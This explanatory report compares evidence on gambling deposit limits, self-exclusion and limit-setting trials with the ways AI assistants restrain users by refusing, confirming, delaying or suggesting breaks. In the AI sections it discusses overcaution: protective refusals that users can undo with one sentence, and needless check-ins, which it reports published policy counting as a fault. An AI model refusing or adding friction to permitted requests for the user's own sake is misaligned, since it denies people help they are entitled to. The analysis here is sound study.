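# What Evidence on Gambling Limits and Self-Exclusion Teaches About AI Assistants That Restrain Their Users

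## How gambling restraints work and what AI assistants do that resembles them

Gambling operators give their customers ways to gamble less. Customers can cap their deposits, ask for reminders of how long a session has lasted, or request a ban lasting years. Some governments also impose caps on all customers. AI assistants now do similar things when they decline some requests, ask before taking actions such as booking or buying something, and suggest breaks. In both settings, a restraint is any feature that refuses, delays, caps or discourages an action to protect the user who wants to take it.

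### One gambler, from registration to a bad night

Tom, an invented customer aged 30, opens an account with a British online casino in December 2026. Before he can play, the site has to ask him to set a financial limit. The current wording of the rule, in force since 30 September 2026, is in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*. Sites must present setting a limit as the default choice, and a customer who wants none has to say so and confirm it. Tom types his figure into a box that is deliberately left empty. *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025), written for the regulator, explains that a suggested amount could nudge people towards a limit that is wrong for them.

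A deposit limit caps the money a person can pay into a gambling account in a set period. Tom sets limits of £50 a day and £200 a week. The stricter limit always applies, so if he pays in £50 on each of four days, he can pay in nothing more until the week restarts. British operators may now use the name "deposit limit" only for the "gross" version, which ignores withdrawals. The Gambling Commission had noticed that operators were using the same name for different things.

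The differences are large. Suppose that on his first evening Tom deposits £50 and bets £120 in total by betting his winnings again. The games pay back £100. He withdraws £20 and leaves £10 in the account.

| Kind of limit | What it counts | Tom's first evening |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit limit | Money paid in | £50 |
| Net deposit limit | Money paid in, minus withdrawals | £30 |
| Stake limit | Total amount bet | £120 |
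| Loss limit | Total amount bet, minus winnings | £20 |

A £50 stake limit would have ended his evening early, while a £50 loss limit would have let him lose another £30. A deposit limit doesn't restrict money already in the account, so a player who wins £500 can bet all of it. British operators must offer deposit limits and may also offer stake and loss limits. Separately, the law caps the stake on each spin of an online slot. According to the law firm Wiggin, the maximum has been £5 since 9 April 2025, and £2 for players aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025.

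Tom can also ask some sites to cap the hours he plays. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 13* requires a weaker measure for online casino games, called a "reality check". The screen shows how long the session has lasted, at intervals the customer chooses. Tom has to acknowledge the message before he can start a new game, but he can then keep playing.

Two weeks later, he has lost his £50 by ten o'clock at night and tries to pay in more. The site blocks the payment until the next daily period starts. He can ask for a higher limit, but the increase takes effect only after at least 24 hours, and only if he comes back and confirms it. Deleting the limit would require the same wait and confirmation, because the Gambling Commission treats removal as an increase. If he asked for a lower limit, the site would have to apply it immediately.

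Other interruptions may reach a player during play. Pop-up messages can show the odds, compare the player with others, or include a question about time and money spent. Some countries also enforce breaks. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes German rules that include a minimum time between two games and a compulsory pause when a player switches between slots and table games. The UK Government's *UK Gambling White Paper* (2023) lists "indicators of harm" that online operators have to monitor. If a player's account shows these indicators, someone from the company may send a personal message or call.

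The next morning Tom wants to stop for a while. The Gambling Commission's *Remote time-out facility* requires the casino to offer him a pause of 24 hours, a week, a month, or another period up to six weeks. If that seems too little, he can self-exclude by asking the casino to bar him for a chosen period. Under the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion* code, the casino must then close his account, return his balance, take him off its marketing lists within two days, and take all reasonable steps to keep him out. If he later wants to return, the Gambling Commission's *Remote ordinary code* requires him to phone or visit in person and then wait a day.

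That ban covers only one company. To cover the others, Tom needs GAMSTOP, a free national register that bars a person from every licensed gambling site and app for at least six months, one year or five years. He cannot cancel during that minimum period. According to GAMSTOP's *Corporate history*, the ban then stays in place until the person calls and asks for its removal.

### Four features that separate one restraint from another

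Four features matter more than names when comparing these tools: who decides on the restraint, whether it binds the user or only notifies them, how quickly the user can undo it, and how much of the market it covers.

Tom's limit was voluntary because he chose it and could have declined to set one. The effect of voluntary tools depends heavily on uptake, the share of users who turn them on. A mandatory limit is one that every user must have, though the user may still pick the amount. In Germany, for example, each player must choose a personal monthly deposit limit, and the state caps it at €1,000. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, note that a family member or an operator can also start an exclusion without the gambler's agreement, and that Swiss casinos must exclude people they believe are gambling beyond their means.

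It is hard to judge whether a restraint binds without knowing how fast the user can undo it. A binding limit stops the activity when the user reaches it, while a reality check only informs the user. But a limit that Tom could raise with one click at ten at night would do little more than inform him. A British deposit limit binds because the user must wait 24 hours to raise it, and GAMSTOP is much stronger mainly because its wait is much longer.

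Most limits are weakest in their coverage. Tom's £50 limit applies to one account and doesn't stop him from opening another elsewhere. Harris and Griffiths (2016), in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, note that a player who reaches a limit on one site may switch to another, so they suggest central limits across all of a person's accounts. Moving the restrained activity to another account, company or product is called displacement. Auer and Griffiths reported that in 2022 Norway capped losses at its state-owned operator and Austria capped deposits at its only licensed online casino, whereas Germany's ceiling applied to all licensed operators together, with a government database to add up each player's deposits. Even Germany's ceiling doesn't cover unlicensed operators, so regulators watch channelisation, the share of gambling, counted in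 players or in money, that stays with licensed operators.

### Why people set limits in advance

Most of these tools are based on the idea that people choose differently when calm than while gambling. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, calls these "cold" and "hot" states. A person in a cold state thinks clearly and might decide to spend no more than £50. In a hot state, emotion affects the decision and the person spends more than planned. The organisation calls this an intention-behaviour gap.

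Gamblers can become emotionally aroused during play, after losses or wins, or dissociate, becoming so absorbed that they lose track of time and money. Harris and Griffiths set out the two principles on which limit-setting rests. The person should decide while not emotionally aroused, and should then have to keep to the decision for the rest of the session. Much of the British rulebook follows from these principles. The prompt to set a limit comes before the first deposit, before play begins. Reductions to a limit take effect at once, but increases are delayed because a wish to gamble more could easily come from being caught up in the game, while a wish to gamble less is unlikely to.

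A tool of this kind is a commitment device, which makes it more difficult, or at least more awkward, to go back on an intention. Commitment devices can be hard, such as a fine people agree to pay if they fail, or soft, such as a site's reminder to customers of the reason they gave for setting a limit.

The same theory supports enforced breaks, since an interruption might end the dissociation and let the player think again. An opposing theory holds that starting a habitual behaviour creates a drive to complete it, so an interruption alone causes craving and may send the player back keener than before. Experiments can test which theory is right. The general argument for setting limits early also has weaknesses. A calm person can still choose badly, by setting a limit so high that it never takes effect or by failing to foresee how a losing night will feel. A heated state may last longer than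 a 24-hour wait. Philosophers discuss, under the name of self-binding, whether the earlier choice should govern the later one at all.

### What AI assistants do

An assistant has several ways to restrain its user, and each has a rough counterpart in Tom's story. The table lists them beside four gambling tools.

| Restraint | Who decides | Binds or notifies | How quickly the user can undo it | What it covers |
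|---|---|---|---|---|
| British deposit limit | Customer | Binds deposits | 24 hours, then a confirmation | One account |
| Reality check | Customer | Notifies | At once | One operator |
| GAMSTOP | Customer | Binds | After six months to five years | All licensed sites |
| German monthly ceiling | State | Binds deposits | Not by the customer alone | All licensed operators |
| Assistant refuses | Developer | Binds | Sometimes by giving a reason | One assistant |
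| Assistant asks for confirmation | Developer or user | Notifies | At once | One assistant |
| Assistant delays an action | Developer or user | Binds for a time | When the wait ends | One assistant |
| Assistant suggests a break | Developer | Notifies | At once | One assistant |
| Assistant holds the user to a limit | User | Depends on how it treats a change of mind | Usually at once | One assistant |

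A refusal is often easy to undo, though it may look like the firmest restraint an assistant has. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, publishes a document on how it wants Claude to behave. In one of its examples, a user asks about medication overdoses and claims to be a nurse, which Claude cannot check. Anthropic's view is that Claude should generally answer anyway, with care, unless the context makes the claim implausible or calls for more caution. A user can thus get past a protective default with a single sentence and no waiting period. Users can also switch some defaults off. Someone who only wants to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

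Claude differs from GAMSTOP even more in coverage. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell people what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. This openly accepts displacement, the move to another provider that a national gambling register tries to prevent.

Asking for confirmation works much like a reality check. The assistant stops before it buys the flight, the user says yes, and the purchase goes through. The drawback is annoyance, and Anthropic counts checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. A break reminder is even milder. OpenAI's *Optimizing ChatGPT* announced "gentle reminders during long sessions". A true delay would be closer to the 24-hour rule. For example, an assistant might hold an expensive late-night order until morning and then ask whether the user still wants it.

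Holding a user to a limit is the closest match to Tom's £50 limit, and the most awkward for an assistant whose job is to follow instructions. Suppose a user writes on Monday, "Don't let me spend more than £100 on clothes this month," and on Friday asks for a £150 coat. Anthropic's general rule is that later instructions take precedence over earlier ones, so the user could lift the limit at any time. One exception is that a user can set up a game whose terms determine how Claude should treat what the user says later. A spending limit could plausibly work the same way if the user spelled out on Monday what should happen on Friday. Anthropic also asks for more caution with instructions that unlock behaviour than with instructions to be more conservative. The British deposit rules have the same asymmetry, but they also impose a waiting period.

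Third parties can also restrain users. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes quiet hours that a parent can set for a teenager, somewhat as a relative can ask a casino to exclude a gambler. But either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, which ends the restraint.

### Protecting the user and protecting other people

Many refusals by AI assistants are meant to protect other people, not the user. When an assistant declines to help with a biological weapon, it protects the people the weapon might kill, and nobody would think of letting the user opt out. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes both purposes in its aim of preventing serious harm "to users or others". Anthropic separates them more sharply. It wants Claude to respect people's choices within their own lives "even if this potentially means harming themselves". If someone is set on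 a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can voice concern but should accept that the decision belongs to that person, whereas a user's consent does not justify helping with a request that threatens somebody else.

The evidence on gambling restraints is relevant only to refusals meant to protect the user. It concerns people whom a limit stops for their own sake, who may have asked for it, and who may resent it an hour later. It does not apply to how firmly an assistant should refuse someone who wants to poison another person. The two kinds of refusal can overlap, since a gambler's losses also affect a partner or children, and a question about overdoses could come from someone planning to hurt another person. A restraint counts as protecting the user if there would still be reason for it were the user the only person affected.

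### How researchers measure the result

The most direct measure of whether a restraint works is net loss, the total a person bets minus the total that person wins back. Tom's net loss on his first evening was £20. Net loss measures the financial harm itself, but luck makes it very noisy.

Theoretical loss removes the luck. It multiplies the amount bet by the house advantage, the share of each stake that the operator expects to keep in the long run, and adds up the results across games:

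theoretical loss = (stake on game 1 × house advantage of game 1) + (stake on game 2 × house advantage of game 2) + …

If Tom's £120 all went on a slot with a 5% house advantage, his theoretical loss was £6. His actual result could have been very different, as roulette shows. A player who puts £1 on a single number for 1,000 spins of a wheel with one zero has a theoretical loss of about £27, but the standard deviation of the actual result is about £185, and more than four in ten such players will finish ahead. Researchers who judge a restraint by net loss could therefore mistake a lucky month for success. Theoretical loss depends on how much people gamble and at what odds, so it suits studies of behaviour, but it does not show whether players could afford their actual losses. When the figures come from one operator's records, both measures also leave out bets placed with other operators.

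Gross gaming revenue is the total stakes taken minus the prizes paid, before wages, taxes and other costs. It can be calculated for one company or a whole country. It roughly equals customers' combined net losses, so a restraint that saves customers money reduces the operator's revenue by about the same amount.

None of these figures measures harm, because a loss of £500 may be trivial to one person and ruinous to another. Surveys commonly measure harm with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a set of nine questions about the past twelve months. The questions cover, for example, whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back another day to try to win money back, borrowed money to gamble, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", for a total of 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more counts as problem gambling, 3 to 7 as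 moderate risk and 1 or 2 as low risk. The index captures distress that account records cannot show, but it depends on people's memory and honesty. Because it covers a whole year, it is also slow to reflect the effect of a limit set last month.

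## Betting records of people who set limits

Online gambling companies record every deposit and bet, so researchers with access to these records can compare customers who set a limit with customers who did not, without relying on anyone's memory. In several such studies, the customers who set limits went on to gamble less than the others, but it is much less clear that the limits were the reason.

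### What happened after people set or reached a limit

Griffiths, Auer and Hopfgartner (2020), in *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure*, studied 49,560 customers of the online gambling company Kindred over a year. They ranked the players by the total each had bet over three months. In the top tenth, players who had set a limit bet significantly less a year later than players who had not. Neither age nor gender made a difference. The researchers concluded that limit-setting "appears to be an effective responsible gambling tool".

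*Voluntary limit setting and player choice in most intense online gamblers* (2013) tracked 5,000 customers of win2day, an Austrian gambling site that capped deposits at €800 a week. These customers had set their own limits below that cap. The heaviest players spent less after setting voluntary spending limits, most clearly on casino games.

Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths also studied reminders. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, makes players of its riskier online games choose a monthly loss limit. When a player's losses pass 80% of that limit, the company sends a message with a link to the remaining budget. Their 2018 paper, *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, covered 54,002 customers with a personal limit, of whom 7,884 received at least one message between January and March 2017. The researchers matched each reminded player with players who had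 received no message but had the same gender, age group and mix of games, and whose stakes and theoretical loss were within about 10% of the reminded player's. They then compared both groups' gambling in May to July with their gambling in January to March.

In 64% of the pairs, the reminded player did better on theoretical loss, compared with the 50% the researchers expected by chance. Reminded players still gambled more than before, but their theoretical loss rose by about 10% on average, compared with about 55% for their matches.

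Even this relative gain is uncertain. The researchers compared each reminded player with the average of about 17 matched players, and a few heavy spenders can raise such an average. If nine people lose £10 each and a tenth loses £910, the average loss is £100, and nine of the ten lost less than that. So more than half of the reminded players could have done better than the average of their matches even if the messages had no effect.

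The reminded players had also chosen tighter limits for their level of play. If two people each lose 900 kroner a month, the one with a limit of 1,000 kroner gets the message and the one with a limit of 5,000 does not. A later difference in their gambling could come from the message, from the tighter limit, or from the caution that led the first person to choose it. Auer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the message from that of the choice of limit.

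The heaviest players mostly dropped out of the analysis because nearly all of them had received a message, which left too few similar players to match them with. The researchers found matches for only 4,692 of the 7,884. The full group had bet an average of 36,913 kroner in three months, compared with 6,035 for the matched group. Among the tenth of matched players with the largest losses, 52% did better than their matches, which is no better than chance. The Norwegian study therefore supports no conclusion about the heaviest players, the group for which Kindred's records gave their clearest result.

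Ontario's public lottery company lets players decide what happens when they reach their limit. A "hard lock" stops them from playing, and a "soft lock" lets them continue. *Setting a hard (versus soft) monetary limit decreases expenditure* (Wohl, Davis and Tabri, 2024) compared both groups' play before and after enrolment. Players with the hard lock bet less, lost less per visit and spent fewer minutes per visit. Players with the soft lock also bet less, but by a smaller amount, and they visited more often. The hard-lock result is based on few people, because about three-quarters of those who chose the hard lock had at most one other recorded visit.

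Records from the betting company bwin are less encouraging. In *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008) followed 47,000 sports bettors for two years after they joined in February 2005. By default, bwin limited deposits to €1,000 in 24 hours and €5,000 in 30 days, and customers could choose a lower monthly limit. The company rejected any deposit over the limit and notified the customer. Only 160 people, or 0.3%, received a notice. The limits began about eight months into the study, after many customers had stopped depositing, but the share was still only about 0.6% among those who deposited later.

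The default ceiling was far above what most people deposited, so few reached it. Among customers who never received a notice, half never deposited more than €50 in any 30 days, and 95% never deposited more than €1,050. After a first notice, bettors placed slightly fewer bets per day but larger ones. Their average bet on events that had not yet started rose from €21 to €44, although the median rose only from €7 to €9. Five of the 160 bettors who received a notice stopped depositing. Broda and colleagues could not tell whether a person had reached the company's ceiling or a limit of their own, so their results combine mandatory and voluntary limits.

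### How losses can fall when a limit does nothing

People may well set a limit after a bad month, but the next month tends to be better with or without a limit, because part of what made the first one bad was temporary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers with identical habits, each has a one-in-five chance of losing £600 in any month and otherwise loses £100, so the long-run average loss is £200 a month. In January, 200 of them lose £600. Half of these then set a deposit limit, as do 40 of the 800 who lost £100. All 140 choose a limit of £5,000, which none of them will ever reach, and everyone gambles exactly as before in February.

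| Group | Customers | Average loss in January | Expected average loss in February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | 140 | £457 | £200 | −56% |
| Set no limit | 860 | £158 | £200 | +26% |

The limit has had no effect, but it appears to have cut losses by more than half while everyone else's losses rose. Real customers have lasting habits and differ from one another, so the false effect would usually be smaller, but the limit would still appear to reduce losses.

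Matching removes much of this error. If the researcher compares only customers who lost £600 in January, losses fall to £200 both for those with a limit and for those without one, and the apparent benefit disappears. The Norwegian pairs and the intensity groups in the Kindred study partly correct for the error in this way.

However, people matched on past spending can still have different intentions. Suppose 50 of the 100 limit-setters who lost £600 had already decided to give up gambling, and did. In February these 100 people would lose £100 on average, half as much as equally heavy players without a limit, even though the £5,000 limit had done nothing. This is called selection, and it occurs when people who set limits differ from those who do not in ways that affect their later gambling. In Ontario, players who chose the hard lock may have been more determined to stop than those who chose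 the soft one.

Selection can also make a limit look worse than it is. People who feel they are losing control of their gambling may set a limit just as their gambling is getting worse. The bwin bettors may likewise have already been raising their stakes when they reached a limit, so their larger bets afterwards are not good evidence that the notice backfired.

When people set a limit, other things that affect their gambling can change at the same time. Bayliss, in *Gambling play tends to moderate after a PGSI self-test*, reports that Ontario players gambled less after taking the Problem Gambling Severity Index self-test. But people probably take such a test when they are already worried, and the lottery company automatically stops sending targeted marketing to high-risk players. Bayliss acknowledges that more work is needed to establish cause.

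Heirene and Wohl (2025) are more confident about limits, writing in *Setting limits on expectations* that there is "robust evidence" that limit-setting tools prevent harm. Three of the five studies they cite for this are the Kindred, win2day and Ontario comparisons. Those results fit equally well with the tools preventing harm and with people who want to cut down being more likely to set limits. Randomised trials can separate the two explanations because chance decides who is asked to set a limit. Commercial ties are another reason for caution, since Norsk Tipping paid for the reminder study.

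### One account is not one person

A drop in betting on one account may also mean that the player is gambling elsewhere instead. Broda and colleagues could not detect this because their records covered only bwin. In the German survey by Auer and Griffiths, 42% of the online slots players who said they had reached the maximum deposit limit also said they had carried on gambling elsewhere. These players had deposited and bet more than the others in the previous 30 days. A study of a single company's records would count them all as having stopped because of the limit.

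This error makes limits look more effective than they are, and it may be largest for the people at greatest risk. Auer and colleagues cite British surveys in which at-risk and problem gamblers were especially likely to use many sites. Account sharing, such as a couple betting through one account, is a smaller problem.

### Who sets limits and who loosens them

The records are much better evidence on simpler matters, such as how many people use limits. *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) examined 39,853 accounts at six Australian betting sites from July 2018 to June 2019. Over that year, 15.8% of customers used a deposit limit, and 83% used no protective tool. In an earlier survey of Australian online bettors, 24.5% reported using deposit limits. People who answer surveys may be unusually likely to use such tools, or may misremember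 their use.

Heirene and Wohl put uptake of limits at between 1% and 17% across studies of account records. They also report newer Australian data from two sites, where 8.5% of about 25,000 customers had an active deposit limit in January 2024. They describe this as an apparent decline from an older figure, but the older figure includes everyone who used a limit at any time in a year, while the newer one includes only customers with a limit active in a single month.

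How a betting site prompts customers to set limits seems to matter a good deal. In May 2019 the Australian government began requiring online betting companies to make customers either set a deposit limit or actively decline one. Five of the six sites in the study already did something like this. At the sixth, the number of limits set in a month rose from 4 to 187, according to the University of Sydney. This before-and-after comparison is also more convincing than the last, because customers did not choose when the rule took effect and the increase was far too large to be ordinary variation. It shows that more people set limits, but it does not show that they lost less money.

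Customers who set deposit limits were much like those who used no tools, both in age and in how they gambled, so the limits did not mainly attract people in trouble. Customers who took a time-out or excluded themselves differed far more. They were younger and more often male, and they placed more bets, staked more and lost more. But the researchers compared totals for the whole year, so a heavy gambler who set a limit and then cut down could have looked average.

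Many people also change their limits after setting them. The University of Sydney reported that about half of those who set deposit limits left them unchanged during the year, one in four loosened them, and one in eight either lowered or removed them. Because the last group includes both people who tightened their limits and people who dropped them, the share who weakened their protection is between a quarter and three-eighths. Many raised or removed their limits even though they had to wait two weeks to do so, compared with at least 24 hours under current British rules.

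In the Norwegian reminder study, players with larger losses were more likely to raise their limits. Over three months, 15% of the matched players in the lowest tenth by losses did so, compared with 38% in the highest tenth. An increase took effect only on the first day of the next month, so a player who hit the limit early could have to wait several weeks. That delay could protect someone on a bad night, but it offers much less protection to a person who wants to gamble more every month.

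### What a high limit signals

Some limits start out too high to restrain most people. The Behavioural Insights Team (2022) reported that more than one in three gambling accounts had monthly limits above £50,000.

The period a deposit limit covers also affects how much someone can deposit. In the Australian data, the median limit was A$100 for a day, A$100 for a week and A$108 for a month. Someone with the median daily limit could deposit A$3,000 in 30 days, about 28 times as much as someone with the median monthly limit.

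Where the choice is more realistic, we can learn something about people from the size of the limits they pick. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) used records from Norsk Rikstoto, which has the exclusive right to offer betting on horse races in Norway. Since 2021, all its customers have had a monthly loss limit, set at 5,000 kroner (roughly €500) unless they choose another. The study compared the last limit each of 104,413 customers had in 2021 with their betting in 2023.

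The company's risk-scoring software rated 2.0% of customers who had chosen a limit of 5,000 kroner or less as being at moderate or high risk of gambling problems at some point in 2023. It gave that rating to 46.0% of customers with limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner. Average losses over the year were about 3,100 kroner in the low-limit group and 40,200 in the high-limit group. Among customers who had been given the default limit of 5,000 kroner, 4.4% were rated at moderate or high risk, more than twice the rate among those who had chosen that amount or less.

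The link between loss limits and risk ratings is partly built in, because the software uses the limits and changes to them to calculate risk. Most customers also still had the same limit in 2023, so the study partly describes steady habits. Average losses, which do not depend on the software, followed a similar pattern, so the link is probably real. Screening for limits above 12,000 kroner would be useful but rough. Customers with such limits made up 11% of the total and about 61% of everyone later rated at moderate or high risk, but more than half of the people flagged this way would not have been rated at risk.

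Tørdal and colleagues' data cannot support their suggestion that a compulsory ceiling of 5,000 kroner a month could be a valuable public health measure. Customers with low limits mostly lost little because they wanted to bet little, and their records do not show what a heavy bettor would do if the law imposed the same limit.

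## Randomised trials of asking people to set a limit

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem in betting records because researchers randomly choose whom to invite to set a limit. People in these trials could still decline, so the trials tested the invitation rather than the limit itself. A trial in which the invitation failed therefore does not show that limits are ineffective.

### Prompts for new customers

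*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a trial with Paf, a publicly governed gambling company from the Åland Islands, an autonomous region of Finland. From 2016, Paf's website randomly divided new customers into four groups. One group was asked to set a weekly deposit limit on the registration form, another just before the first deposit, and another just after it. The fourth group saw no prompt but could find the limit tool on their profile page. The prompt asked "How much are you prepared to spend?" and let people postpone the choice. Customers had to wait seven days to raise or remove a limit.

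The researchers followed 4,328 customers, who mainly played online slots, for 90 days each. The timing of the request had a large effect on whether customers set a limit. Of those asked at registration, 45.0% set one, compared with 38.8% of those asked before their first deposit, 21.9% of those asked after it and 6.5% of those not asked.

Losses hardly differed between customers Paf had prompted and those it hadn't. About 79% of customers lost money either way. Among those who lost money, the typical loss was about 8% lower in the prompted groups, but effects from 20% lower to 7% higher also fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval). Among the tenth of customers who gambled on the most days, the typical loss was 4% higher with a prompt, with a much wider interval.

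Some of the limits did stop people. Roughly half of those who set one after a prompt reached it at least once, and the median weekly limit was only about €50. But about a third of them later raised or removed it. A limit had little chance to affect many other customers, since half the sample gambled on three days or fewer and a quarter never came back after the first day. Ivanova and colleagues also had no record of gambling on other sites.

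Comparing people who set limits with people who don't can be misleading, as the Finnish data show. In the unprompted group, customers who set a limit and kept it typically lost almost three times as much as customers who set none. In the group asked at registration, those who kept their limit typically lost about a third less than those who set none. Both groups had the same tool, but without a prompt it was mostly heavy gamblers who used it, while with a prompt lighter gamblers did too. A researcher with data from only one group could have concluded that limits are harmful or that they are very effective, depending on the group.

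After registering their plan, the researchers restricted the analysis to slots players and replaced theoretical loss with net loss as the main measure. They reported both changes. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral post, though the result did not favour the company's tool.

*Safer Gambling Messaging Project evaluation (phase II)*, by Jacob, Larkin and Lawrence for the Behavioural Insights Team, reports a larger trial at 888, an online casino. In June and July 2020, 888 added a deposit limit tool to the last page of its sign-up process for 2,363 new customers whom it rated as high risk. Another 36,728 high-risk customers signed up in the usual way. This increased uptake of the tool, but the report is inconsistent about how much. Its text gives a rise from 1% to 9.3%, while its regression table implies a rise from 1% to about 37%. The two groups still deposited about the same amount of money.

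### Messages to people who have already declined

Prompts to set a limit have much less effect on existing customers. *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021) reports a trial with four Australian betting sites, run five months after the government began requiring sites to make customers set a limit or opt out. The 26,560 people in the main analysis had no limit, so they had in effect already declined to set one. They had all bet on at least five of the previous 30 days.

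The trial had six message groups and a control group that received nothing. The sites sent each person in the message groups one of three messages, by email or inside the customer's account, and repeated it five days later if the person had not set a limit. One message only described the tool, another presented it as a good way to manage spending, and the third said that most users found it helpful. Of the 22,743 people who received a message, 161 (0.71%) set a limit within five days of a message, compared with 3 of 3,817 (0.08%) in the control group.

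The messages made people about nine times as likely to set a limit, but more than 99% still did not set one. The wording made no clear difference, and neither did the choice between email and account message once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Customers opened only about 31% of the emails. The strongest predictor of setting a limit was having had one before, so the messages may work mainly as reminders to people who had used limits before.

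Heirene and Gainsbury also suggest that limits may reduce spending, but their evidence for this is not randomised. It compares 153 people who set a limit with 153 who did not, so selection is again a problem. An industry body, Responsible Wagering Australia, paid for part of the study.

Hing, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*, tried to find a more persuasive message. They surveyed 3,141 regular bettors about different wordings and built a message from the features they preferred. They then recruited 1,249 regular bettors for a trial and texted the message to some of them, weekly or fortnightly, in a personalised or a standard version. After four weeks, 660 people completed a second survey. The message had no detectable effect on whether people without a deposit limit set one.

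Yet 18.4% of those people said they had set a deposit limit during the four weeks, including many who had received no message. Hing and colleagues think the first survey prompted people to set limits by asking about their betting. That is plausible, but everyone took the survey, so the trial has no comparison group to confirm it. The figure is also self-reported, and nearly half the original sample had dropped out.

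Messages from British operators did no better. In a second trial at 888, a pop-up suggested a deposit limit to 2,617 customers when they logged in for the second time. Uptake was no higher than among 9,836 customers who saw no pop-up. The bookmaker Betfred sent safer-gambling messages by email, by text or to the customer's account inbox. Each group had about 10,800 people, and a group of similar size received nothing. Jacob and colleagues found no effect on deposits or time spent playing after one or two weeks. They calculated that the trial had a more than 95% chance of detecting a 1% change in deposits.

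The same evaluation shows how methods weaker than a randomised trial can mislead. Genting Casinos emailed all the customers concerned, so the evaluators could only compare play before and after. Average play time rose by 132 minutes after one of the emails, but Genting had sent it five days after people opened their accounts, so most of the four-week "before" period fell before they were customers.

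### When a bank does the asking

A bank's limit can cover more gambling sites than an operator's, because customers use the same debit card on many of them. In November 2024, Danske Bank promoted two gambling tools to its British customers. One capped a customer's gambling payments over 30 days, and the other blocked all of them. Both took effect immediately, and lifting either one took at least 72 hours.

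The Behavioural Insights Team randomly divided 9,701 customers into three groups. All had recently spent at least £150 on gambling in a four-week period, after subtracting the money that came back to their accounts. One group received a message in the banking app about the free tools. Another received a message that asked how much they thought they spent on gambling each month and told them most people underestimate it. The third received nothing.

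About 64% of recipients opened their message, but only 57 people across all three groups set up a new limit or block. Neither message clearly increased that number. Over the next 11 weeks, average weekly gambling deposits were 1.2% lower in the group told about free tools than in the group sent no message (interval from 9.2% lower to 6.9% higher). In the group sent the question about spending, they were 3.0% lower than in the group sent no message (interval from 9.9% lower to 3.9% higher).

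The Behavioural Insights Team sees some promise in the estimates for deposits, net spending and tool use because all three are in the hoped-for direction. This is weak support, since deposits and net spending come largely from the same transactions. Tool use also cannot explain a 3% fall, because the question about spending led only about two more people to use the tools, out of more than 3,200. If the fall was real, people must have cut down after reading the message, without using the tools.

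Danske Bank's customers had to call or message staff to set up either tool, which probably discouraged some of them. Of the few who clicked for more information, between 18% and 31% set one up, although they were probably keener to begin with. Trials with gambling operators give better evidence that convenience matters. When Sky Betting and Gaming put a direct link to its tools in an email, the share of recipients who set a deposit limit rose from 6.9% to 8.5%. At bet365, simplifying access raised the use of safer gambling tools from about 6% to 12%. However, the team's early trials of this kind increased uptake without changing how people gambled.

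Some people decline because they see no need for a limit. In the Australian text-message trial, 61% of bettors without a deposit limit said at the start that they were unlikely to set one. *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) found that the average frequent bettor in its experiment expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar bet. People who expect to lose nothing have little reason to cap their deposits, and a shorter sign-up process will not change that.

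### How large an effect the trials could detect

The Australian messages raised uptake by 0.63 percentage points. Suppose that a limit cuts a person's losses by 30%, which would be an excellent result, and that the people who set limits lose about as much as everyone else. The effect of the messages on average losses is then:

fall in average losses = rise in uptake × cut per person = 0.0063 × 0.30 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

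Among 1,000 customers who lose £100 each, about six more would set a limit, saving £30 apiece. The group would save about £190 out of £100,000. Even if those six lost twice the average, the saving would be only 0.4%.

Hardly any trial could detect such a small change. Halving the change to be detected quadruples the sample needed. Betfred needed about 10,800 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 1% change, so detecting a change of 0.19% would take about 28 times as many, or about 300,000 per group.

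The table applies the same assumed 30% cut to four of the trials. For Paf, "spending" means net loss among those who lost money; for 888 and Danske Bank, it means deposits.

| Trial | Rise in uptake, in percentage points | Expected change in spending | Measured change in spending (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paf, three prompts combined | 29 | −9% | −8% (−20% to +7%) |
| 888, new sign-up page | 8 or 36 | −2.5% or −11% | +1% (−4% to +7%) |
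| Australian betting sites, all messages | 0.63 | −0.2% | No randomised comparison reported |
| Danske Bank, free tools message | About 0.3, possibly zero | −0.1% | −1% (−9% to +7%) |

The Australian and Danske Bank trials are good evidence that messages persuade very few people to set a limit. Because so few did, average spending would have looked much the same whether limits worked well or did nothing, so the trials provide almost no evidence about whether limits work. *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford IFDM, calls voluntary limits "largely ineffective". That is a fair description of what happens when companies offer limits and hope that people use them, but the message trials don't show that limits are ineffective for the people who set them.

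Paf's trial comes closer to testing the effect of limits, because its prompts raised the share of people who set one by 29 percentage points. But its result is consistent both with a 30% cut in gambling by each person who set a limit and with no cut at all. Ivanova and colleagues say their trial cannot show whether setting a limit affects how much people gamble.

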